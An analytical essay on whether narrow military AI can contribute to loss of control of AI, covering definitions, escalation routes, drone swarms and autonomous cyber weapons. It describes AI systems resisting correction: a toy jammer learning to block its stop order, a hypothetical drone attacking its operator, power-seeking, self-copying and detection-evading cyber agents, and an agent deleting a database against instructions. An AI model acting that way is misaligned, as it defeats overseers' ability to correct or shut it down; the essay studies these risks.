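# Whether narrow military AI can contribute to loss of control

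## Narrow military AI, general agents and what loss of control means

Narrow military AI is software trained for one military task, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, jamming a radar or spreading persuasive messages. It may do that task better than any person, but it cannot make plans outside it. A general agent is an AI system that can plan, act and use tools to pursue goals across many domains. Most writing about people losing control of AI concerns general agents. The worry is that one might pursue something its developers never intended, and that nobody could then correct it or switch it off. Armed forces have much longer experience with narrow systems than with general agents, and they compete to have better ones than their rivals.

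People disagree about whether a lead in narrow military AI could contribute to a loss of control. Some think narrow weapons bring accidents, escalation and deliberate harm, but that losing control of AI is a separate problem. Others think narrow systems raise the risk indirectly, through the pressures they create. A third view is that narrow systems become dangerous once a general agent can operate them, and a fourth is that people can lose control without any agent being involved. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "loss of control" means, since the phrase has several definitions and a narrow system could satisfy only some of them.

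### How three narrow systems work

Target recognition turns an image from a sensor, such as an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or an imaging radar, into a ranked list of detections. A neural network trained on many labelled images converts the pixels into numerical features such as edges and shapes. From these it computes candidate boxes and gives each box a score for every class it was trained to recognise, such as 0.91 for tank and 0.06 for truck. The software then deletes duplicate boxes around the same object, drops those below a threshold and sorts the rest by score. The inputs are the pixels, usually with the sensor's position and the time, and the only output is the list. Whether a detection leads to a shot depends on who or what receives the list, which may be an analyst at a screen or, in some munitions, a guidance computer that steers towards the highest-scoring box.

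When targets are rare, even a network that classifies most objects correctly can produce mostly false detections, depending on its threshold. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and the network flags 95 per cent of the tanks and 2 per cent of everything else. It will list 95 tanks and 198 other vehicles. About two thirds of the list is wrong, although the network has sorted 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly. A higher threshold reduces false detections but misses more tanks, and people have to choose that trade-off in advance.

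Adaptive jamming adds a feedback loop. A receiver samples the radio spectrum and measures a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them. A classifier compares these measurements with known emitters and estimates which radar is transmitting and what it is doing, such as searching the sky or tracking one aircraft. The system then chooses a waveform, such as noise that masks the radar's echo or a delayed copy of the radar's pulse that makes a target appear at the wrong distance. The jammer transmits, then samples the spectrum again to measure the effect. This measurement is difficult because the jammer has no access to the enemy operator's screen. It has to infer success from changes in the radar's signal, for example when the radar drops out of tracking mode or switches to a new frequency.

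A simple learning rule shows how such a loop improves. The jammer stores an estimated value Q(w) for each waveform w and, after each attempt, updates it:

Q(w) ← Q(w) + α(r − Q(w))

Here r is the measured effect, between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly new results displace old ones. If a waveform's value is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the radar loses its track (r = 1), the value rises to 0.6. The jammer mostly transmits the waveform with the highest value and occasionally tries another. Its inputs are radio signals, and its possible actions are the combinations of frequency, timing, power and waveform that its transmitter can produce.

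Automated influence uses a similar loop on people. An operator sets an aim, such as weakening support for a war. Software groups social-media users by what they have posted and where they live, then picks the group that seems most likely to respond. A language model writes several versions of a message, accounts under the operator's control post them, and the software counts clicks, shares and replies. In the next round, it favours the versions that did well. The system takes in profile data and response counts, and can choose the audience, text, account and time of posting. Clicks are a poor measure of whether people have changed their minds, so a system can get steadily better at attracting clicks while persuading few people.

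This third example is less clearly narrow, because the language model that writes the messages may also be able to write code or plan a journey. The system is narrow because the software around the model requests and passes on only messages. New connections would not turn an image recogniser into a general agent, but an influence system could become one if its engineers replaced the fixed loop and let the language model choose its own next steps.

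### What a general agent has in addition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the dangerous kind of system by three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The second, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third, strategic awareness, means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware planner could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, how events would unfold if it resisted being switched off.

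Some existing systems plan, in Carlsmith's sense, but lack strategic awareness, and others, such as thermostats, do not plan at all. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans but models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness.

By these tests, a target recogniser has neither of the last two properties. It maps an image to a list and does not evaluate courses of action. The jammer comes closer to having them. With the simple rule above, it only repeats what has worked. A more advanced design might predict a radar's responses several moves ahead, which would be planning like AlphaGo's, but limited to signals. Neither jammer design represents its own off-switch or the budget of the force that owns it.

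The influence system is the hardest to classify. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of power-conferring tasks, so a good enough system would have advanced capability. Its language model may also have extensive knowledge of governments, money and computers. But for Carlsmith, a system counts as strategically aware only if it *uses* such knowledge to generate its plans, and a fixed loop that only scores messages does not do this.

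Carlsmith's argument depends on the three properties together. An agent that plans using a model of the world that includes itself can work out that staying switched on, or getting more money and computing power, would help with almost any objective. Acting on that conclusion is called power-seeking. He contrasts a power-seeking agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

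A military system made of narrow parts is not necessarily narrow as a whole. Carlsmith does not require a planner to be a single program, and he gives a toy example of a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. No component aims to raise earnings, but the combined system plans to raise them, and does so with strategic awareness. He adds that people would have designed the whole for that purpose. A headquarters could in principle combine systems that recognize targets, predict enemy moves and assign aircraft in the same way.

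### Misuse, accident, structure and escalation

AI can cause harm without an agent of this kind. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that most analysts sorted the dangers into two groups, misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, most clearly with malice. The paper mentions fears that better drones and target recognition could lead to a new kind of mobile bomb. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

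Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents captures only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes the environment and incentives so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war even though the trains ran as designed. Misuse or an accident would have been much less likely if a particular person had acted differently, whereas changing one person's conduct does little to reduce a structural risk.

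The categories overlap. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars.

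Escalation is the start or growth of an armed conflict beyond what its parties first intended. It is an outcome that any of the three routes can lead to. A faction might post forged videos to provoke a war. A recogniser might label an airliner as a bomber, and an air-defence crew might fire. Zwetsloot and Dafoe develop the structural route. Better collection and processing of data might let one state find the missiles and submarines that another relies on for retaliation. The second state, fearing that it could lose them, would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. The fighting itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the plausibility of this scenario an open question, but it shows how target recognition that works as intended could add to the danger of war.

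Their scheme has no separate category for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. In 2019, misalignment would have counted as unintended behaviour, and so as an accident. Later classifications often list it separately, which is useful here because "accident" then covers only a system that fails or behaves in a way nobody intended, without working against its operators.

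### Competing definitions of loss of control

Recent definitions of loss of control mostly cover only general-purpose AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the words "no clear path to regaining control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether the term covered cases where recovery was possible but very costly. The 2026 definition includes those cases.

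The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly, as the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The passage also lists possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to the subject. The definition doesn't require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, it covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

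The Code applies much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which deals with loss of control, covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not cover a maker of radar jammers. While drafting the chapter, its chairs assumed there were some 5 to 15 such providers.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition does not address whether people can regain control. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, keeps the older condition that there be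 no clear path to regaining control. It also includes cases in which people cede control passively, without any AI system undermining it. It covers only general-purpose AI and gives self-driving cars as an example of the narrow systems it excludes.

Two other usages are much broader. In a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, loss of control includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", and the bill does not require the system to be general. In older defence documents, which Stix and colleagues also reviewed, the phrase often has nothing to do with AI. It can mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the loss or theft of information, a mishap or near-mishap in air combat, or interference with command and control.

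| Definition | What is out of control | Must recovery be hard? | Could a narrow system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI systems | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU Code of Practice, European Commission | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | No | By its wording yes, by its scope no |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Not stated | No |
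| Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues | Advanced general-purpose AI systems | Yes, no clear path back | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | No | Yes |
| Older defence usage | A weapon, aircraft, information or command link | No | Yes |

The "no" entries are not findings about narrow systems. The Singapore Consensus excludes these systems through its choice of subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers more of a reason. It lists abilities that an AI system would probably need, in some combination, to cause loss of control, including long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and copying itself to other machines. An influence system might have one of the listed abilities, persuasion, and a jammer has none. But this reasoning applies to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It is much weaker for passive loss of control, in which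 people come to depend on a system's output and can no longer question it. A system that ranks targets could have that effect without any of the listed abilities.

The entries also fit the recogniser and the jammer better than the influence system. Bengio and colleagues count any system that "can perform or can be adapted to perform a wide range of tasks" as general-purpose. Many language models meet that definition even when the software around them uses them only to write propaganda.

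*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from alignment, because people may still control a misaligned system if the safety measures around it are strong enough. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so a system can cause it just by being unpredictable, even if it doesn't seek power. The paper leaves that case out of its assessment because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) redefines control itself as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them.

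### Three degrees of loss of control

Since the definitions differ on how bad and how lasting a loss of control must be, Stix and colleagues propose degrees of it, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from taking further unintended actions and by stopping the harmful process it has already started.

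*Deviation*, the lowest degree, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The Apollo researchers based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. *Bounded loss of control* lies above that limit and covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* begins at existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The researchers found no accepted dollar figure for this upper threshold and call the line on their chart illustrative. They count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, and they go on to examine how limiting an AI system's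 access could prevent both.

To see where existing scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Eight were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the lower line, which is one of their reasons for excluding deviations. This reason is fairly weak because people who write AI scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones. The lower line could also have been set elsewhere, since the same government assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure.

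A larger difficulty is that persistence could not be measured separately. The paper uses the same estimate of economic damage for both scales, so in practice a costly event also counts as a persistent one. This matters a good deal for narrow military systems. One of the paper's examples of bounded loss of control is an AI system that escalates a military conflict and triggers mutual bombing. Suppose that a recogniser's false detection started such an exchange. Its operators could switch it off within minutes, so the first part of persistence would be close to zero, but the bombing could go on for weeks. The damage would put the event well inside the bounded degree without showing whether people had lost control of an AI system or only of a war.

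## The case that narrow systems bring only accidents, escalation and misuse

Many people who worry about losing control of AI treat narrow weapons as a separate problem, but they seldom spell out why. Anthony Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against some autonomous weapons, had a strong impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the issue's importance. Yet he had never seen their argument in any detail or in writing. It seems to rest on three premises:

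1. A catastrophic loss of control requires a system that works against people's attempts to correct it.
2. To do that, the system needs a model of the people who oversee it, and actions that can affect them.
3. A targeting model or a jammer has neither.

If all three premises hold, a narrow system cannot cause a catastrophic loss of control by itself, and its dangers are accidents, escalation and misuse. The first is about time, because when a faulty system does not resist, people can find the fault and switch the system off, usually before the damage becomes catastrophic. The second is a weaker version of Carlsmith's strategic awareness, since it requires a model of the overseers but not of the wider world. The third follows from the narrow inputs and outputs of these systems.

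Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe the dangers of AI weapons in similar terms. Their examples include a targeting model trained on forest images that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They treat existential risk from future general AI as a separate concern that offers little help in regulating the weapons armies already use. However, they do not limit the risks to accidents, escalation and misuse, since they also list the erosion of human oversight.

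### A jammer with the wrong reward

A badly designed jammer illustrates the premises. Its engineers want it to blind enemy radars, but they reward it for the share of all transmitters in range that fall silent, because that is easy to measure. The ten transmitters in range are two enemy radars and eight friendly radios. Waveform A puts noise on the radar frequencies and silences both radars, which earns a reward of 0.2. Waveform B spreads noise across the whole band and silences one radar and six friendly radios, which earns 0.7.

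With the learning rule from the previous section, starting values of zero and α at 0.2, five tries of each waveform bring A's value to 0.13 and B's to 0.47. From then on the jammer mostly transmits B, which jams the radars less effectively and cuts off friendly troops.

This jammer is misaligned in a limited sense, but it cannot stop engineers from correcting the error in its reward. A stronger transmitter would increase its reward, but its stored values cover only waveforms, and no choice of waveform can get it a stronger transmitter. It also cannot hide the error, because it has no information about whether anyone is checking its behaviour. It will jam friendly radios in an exercise as readily as in a battle. If the exercise includes friendly radios, the troops will notice the jamming, and the engineers can then change the reward.

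The second premise might not hold if the order to stop also arrives by radio, on a channel that waveform B drowns out. The jammer would then keep running after the operators sent the order. Under the simple rule, the jammer would block the order only by chance, because the rule values each waveform's immediate effect and gives no reward for staying on. Many other learning methods add up reward over time. If engineers trained a jammer that way, in a simulator where the stop order ended the run, waveforms that blocked the order would collect reward for longer and their values would rise. The jammer would learn to block the order without having any model of an operator.

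So the second premise is too strong, but a weaker version holds. The jammer learned to resist only the kind of correction it met in training. If an operator pulls out the power cable, the jammer has no learned way to resist and cannot work one out. To cause a catastrophe, a system would probably have to keep resisting while people tried one method after another, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some model of what they might try next.

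### The Patriot shootdowns and the "rogue drone"

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that the software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, so these two made up 18 per cent of the total.

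The error rate was tiny relative to the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The shootdowns were a large share of the engagements because real targets were so rare, as with the tanks in the earlier example. The Board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that air-defence units shared too little data. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and training had taught the operators to trust the software.

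Patriot dates from the early 1980s and is closer to automation than to modern AI, but its failure is the type that the separation argument predicts. The software misclassified aircraft, and nothing in it resisted correction. After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders barred crews from using the launchers' fully automatic mode (Trench Art, *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*).

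That correction came after three deaths in Iraq, and it could have come much sooner. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but software upgrades did not fully address it and operators' training did not cover it. Patriot's organisational culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". People can evidently leave a fault in place for years even when the machine does nothing to prevent a fix. This somewhat weakens the first premise, which assumes that they will act before the damage becomes catastrophic.

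A story circulated in 2023 about a simulated drone that killed its human operator, but a US Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a London conference that the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to fire. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reports the denial and Hamilton's later statement that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

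The story is therefore no evidence that a narrow weapon has attacked its operator. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. It could happen in a simulator, for the same reason that a jammer could learn to block its stop order, but the simulation would have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower and keep awarding it points afterwards. Designers could prevent this quite easily. The War Zone asked why they would only deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could block such attacks entirely, for example by restricting where the drone could strike.

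### How far physical weapons could go

An armed drone that escaped human control would still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which would limit the damage it could do. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, conclude that losing control of one such weapon would resemble an industrial accident and fall short of a catastrophe. This is a good argument about a single weapon, but it is less reassuring if there are millions of them.

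Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, examined the larger case in 2018. The title refers to a film in which small drones find people and kill them with explosive charges. Turchin began with a deliberately crude model of 10 billion people and one drone for each death. At $30 for a small camera drone, the fleet would cost $300 billion before anyone had paid to deliver it, and with about ten minutes of battery life each drone could travel only one or two kilometres. Turchin concluded that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

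- Artificial general intelligence arrives late relative to narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become very cheap, at less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones themselves.
- Military postures encourage swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

The price limit is not very firm, since the same paper elsewhere allows $10 a drone. At that price the fleet would cost $100 billion, which Turchin takes as the most a superpower would pay for such a weapon. The first condition looks less likely to hold now than in 2018, because general-purpose AI has advanced quickly. Turchin put the chance of human extinction from swarms at roughly 1 per cent, without deriving the figure. He thought drones were much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

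Turchin also considers ways around the fuel limit. Small combustion engines might extend a drone's range to about 1,000 kilometres, and drones with solar cells could rest, recharge and travel perhaps 10 kilometres a day. A lost solar drone would be like a landmine that could move and look for targets. But recharging does not replace ammunition, so a fleet of drones that explode on use could kill only about one person per drone, unless each explosion killed several.

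A toy program in Turchin's paper poses a bigger problem for the separation argument. It tells a machine to find a human, kill the human and repeat. If a state already had a huge robotic army, a mistaken command or a hacker could set off an equally simple program. The software would need no model of its overseers and would not resist them, but people might have no time to intervene once millions of drones were in flight. A defender of the separation argument can fairly call this an accident or misuse, but then the first premise holds only if "loss of control" is defined to exclude such a case.

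### Mass killing by choice

These weapons could kill on a large scale while remaining under human control. Aguirre estimates that small armed drones could cost $100 each in mass production. If half of them fail, each death takes two drones, or $200, and he doubles that to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a single shipping container. Aguirre classes them as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many people without commanding an army. He thinks their use is more likely because they could also select victims by face, uniform or ethnic group and leave buildings standing.

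The price of a swarm is not extraordinary for a weapon of mass destruction. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead and $48.5 million for a US Minuteman III missile with its three warheads. They think swarms may be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. But developing a swarm would cost far less than developing a nuclear weapon and would not require fissile material.

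Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions, over anything from minutes to several years. They judge that swarms are unlikely to reach it in the near future, based partly on how many drones industry is likely to produce. In 2019 the defence information group Janes expected the world to buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

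Later evidence counts against that forecast. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Russia had launched more than 2,800 Lancets, a single type of attack drone, although Janes may have been counting larger aircraft. Civilian factories also make far more drones than military factories do, and people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Making enough drones therefore looks like a fairly weak obstacle. It seems more important that an attacker would have to deliver them across several regions, and that the states best able to do this already have weapons at least as destructive.

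### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues see a much greater danger where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. Enough nuclear weapons already exist to cause a global catastrophe. One US war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. A small rise in the chance that someone uses the existing weapons could matter more than a new swarm, so AI could increase the danger without adding any destructive power.

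They describe six routes by which AI could raise that chance and link most of them to particular kinds of escalation. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly escalates to gain an advantage. Inadvertent escalation comes from acting on incorrect information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes a nuclear war between two others. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures lead to nuclear use without a deliberate and properly informed decision.

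| Route | What could happen | Kind of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | AI authorises a launch or draws up targets without human supervision | Accidental |
| Pressure on human decisions | Faster fighting, or fear of a rival's AI, leaves leaders less time to think | Inadvertent or accidental |
| Systems around nuclear command | AI causes failures in power grids, intelligence computers or the transport of warheads | Not specified |
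| False or confusing information | AI-made disinformation makes it harder for leaders to agree on what is true | Catalytic, among others |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | AI helps an attacker disrupt it, or a state mistakes another attack for one on its nuclear forces | Intentional or unintentional, including catalytic |
| Nuclear stability | AI helps a state find the submarines and other forces that a rival needs to retaliate | Intentional, inadvertent or accidental |

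None of these routes requires a general agent or a system that resists correction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the last one to illustrate structural risk, and it could arise from target recognition that works perfectly. Leaders can come under pressure even if the AI is not in service, since they may rush a decision because they overestimate what a rival's system can do.

Automated launch may be the most frightening route, but it seems one of the less likely. Maas and colleagues found that few states showed serious interest in it, and senior US defence officials had ruled it out. They give no probabilities for any of the six routes, so their judgement that nuclear escalation matters more than swarms rests mainly on how destructive a nuclear war would be, and much less on evidence of how much AI changes the likelihood of one.

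### Counting the expected deaths

Aguirre gives a reason to expect those odds to rise. Commanders want predictable weapons, but when autonomous weapons fight one another, an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Both sides therefore have reason to make their weapons faster and less predictable. The weapons might then react to each other too quickly for people to step in.

He weighs this danger against the lives of the soldiers that autonomous weapons would replace. Let N be the number of soldiers expected to die in a war and M the number of people a nuclear war would kill. Pn is the probability that the war leads to a nuclear one if humans fight it, and Py is the probability if autonomous weapons do. The expected deaths are:

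With human soldiers: N + PnM

With autonomous weapons: PyM

Subtracting the first from the second gives the expected extra deaths from using autonomous weapons:

(Py − Pn)M − N

Aguirre's post prints the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which is wrong. If the two probabilities were equal, the printed formula would give zero, although the autonomous weapons would have spared N soldiers. The corrected formula gives −N, as it should. It also gives a break-even point, where the soldiers saved exactly balance the expected victims of nuclear war:

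Py − Pn = N/M

Aguirre assumes that N is at most tens of thousands and that M is between 1 billion and 7 billion. With 50,000 soldiers and 1 billion nuclear deaths, autonomous weapons do more harm than good if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. With 7 billion deaths, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 140,000. The error therefore makes little difference to Aguirre's conclusion for a single war.

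It could matter more over a longer period. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between global powers over the next few decades. Raising those figures by a tenth would add 0.05 to 2 percentage points, or between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths. If autonomous weapons saved the lives of a million soldiers over the same decades and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of war would cancel out the lives saved. The increases calculated above range from half that to 20 times it.

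The rise of one tenth is itself illustrative, and nobody has measured the real effect. It might even be negative if, for example, leaders felt less pressure to escalate because fewer of their own soldiers were dying. Still, the calculation shows how small an increase would outweigh the soldiers' lives. Aguirre also wants limits on these weapons as a precedent for governing general AI, but these figures don't depend on that.

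### Systems that plan within one domain

Cyber weapons are a harder test of the premises than drones or jammers. Dubber and Lazar describe AI agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations without human help. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, but they argued that specialised AI tools could already perform nearly every stage of an attack and mainly needed to be combined. Such a weapon would not run out of fuel or ammunition. It could copy itself to other computers, and defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every copy.

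The third premise is doubtful for a weapon that has to stay inside an enemy's network. Such a weapon needs to avoid detection, survive the deletion of its files and regain access after losing it. If its owners wanted to stop it, they would use much the same methods as the enemy, such as isolating computers, deleting files and changing passwords. The weapon could resist them using only a model of networks and the people who defend them, without any knowledge of politics or money.

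Controlling more computers would help with almost any objective in that domain, so a capable planner might begin to seek power in a limited way. Dubber and Lazar think the weapon could discover copying itself as a strategy, or its designers could build that in. A narrow domain is therefore no protection if it includes the means people would use to correct the system. The jammer's domain included one such means, a radio channel, and a cyber weapon's could include most of the controls its owners have.

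Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that such agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. They argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because traffic follows fixed protocols and carries labels. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt. That is ten times the threshold Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control. The two cases show that simple software can do a great deal of damage, but they are weak evidence about planning because neither program planned.

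Another objection is that copying a large AI model would create enough network traffic to reveal it. Dubber and Lazar answer that intruders in several past breaches moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time, and that a weapon could put small loaders on most machines and install the full model only where there was enough computing power. They concede that running one model across many distant computers would be slow and unreliable with current methods.

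A defender of the separation argument can also reply that the weapon is not narrow. In Dubber and Lazar's main example, a state tells the weapon to disrupt another country's elections. It follows the news, learns from stolen documents when officials will print the voter rolls, and wipes the servers just before they do. This requires understanding much more about the world than how computer networks work. If a general-purpose language model supplies that understanding, the example is better evidence about general agents than about narrow weapons.

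A planner trained only on networks would be a fairer test. Its training would not cover elections, but it could still resist removal, so the third premise would fail for a system that really is narrow. Whether this could be catastrophic would depend on what the networks control. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these is an effective way to coerce an opponent. A planner confined to networks could do little to stop people from disconnecting a power station or waterworks and running it by hand. But much existing infrastructure lacks the manual controls for this, largely because they are expensive and operators trust their outer defences.

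## The case that narrow systems make loss of control more likely indirectly

Narrow systems could make a catastrophic loss of control more likely by changing how people build, use and supervise general agents, even if no narrow system could cause one by itself. The separation argument does not rule this out, because it concerns only what a narrow system itself can do.

To contribute, in this sense, is to raise a probability. The probability of a catastrophic loss of control to a misaligned agent is the product of three terms:

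P = D × A × F

- D is the chance that someone deploys a misaligned general agent.
- A is the chance that this agent then gets decisive access, meaning enough control over computers, money, weapons or people to cause a catastrophe.
- F is the chance that people then fail to stop it.

Suppose state X deploys a target recogniser that finds mobile missile launchers much better than any other. Its rival, state Y, fears losing its launchers in a first strike and decides that its headquarters must work faster.

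| Term | Before | After | What changes in state Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 15% | Y puts a general agent into service after less testing |
| A | 20% | 24% | Y lets the agent issue some orders that officers used to issue |
| F | 50% | 60% | In a tense crisis, staff are slower to notice odd behaviour and to switch the agent off |
| P | 1% | 2.16% | |

The three increases multiply (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.16), so the risk more than doubles although no single term rises by more than half. This happens even though X's recogniser has no goals and no connection to Y's agent, and even if X never fires at anything the recogniser finds.

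The size of the effect depends on the existing risk. If that risk were one in a million, the same changes would add only about another one in a million. The indirect case therefore matters mostly to people who already think misaligned general agents are a serious danger.

### Racing to keep up

The pressure on Y is a structural risk because it could push competent and careful people into a dangerous choice. Uber's engineers faced similar commercial pressure when they switched off their car's emergency braking. Aguirre expects states to respond to pressure in the same way. A government that thinks coming second could be catastrophic will tend to neglect safety, and both sides can end up worse off than if neither had raced.

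The doubtful step in this argument is that a rival's lead in narrow systems would push a state to use a general agent. The obvious answer to a better jammer is another narrow system, such as a radio that changes frequency faster or a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link. A state would have reason to turn to a general agent if it thought the agent could design those countermeasures sooner, or if the fighting had become too fast for its staff to coordinate. The state with the narrow lead could even feel less pressure to use one, because a force that already finds targets and jams radars well has less need to gamble on a system it doesn't understand.

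There is better evidence that armies copy each other quickly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show which systems work and help to spread them. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using groups of drones that coordinated a strike among themselves after one operator had chosen the target. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed attack drone, reverse-engineered it and put its own version into service. But nobody in either case responded to a rival's success with a general agent, and the Shahed case did not involve advanced AI.

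A worried government could probably get a general system quickly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point to partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and expect the most capable general models to be added to existing military tools. This makes it easier to deploy a general system in a hurry, whatever the reason.

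### From smaller wars to loss of control

Fighting could raise all three terms at once. Most research on AI and war concentrates on the great powers, so Kempkey and colleagues studied other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars with armed groups. The three routes they describe from such wars to loss of control correspond closely to D, A and F.

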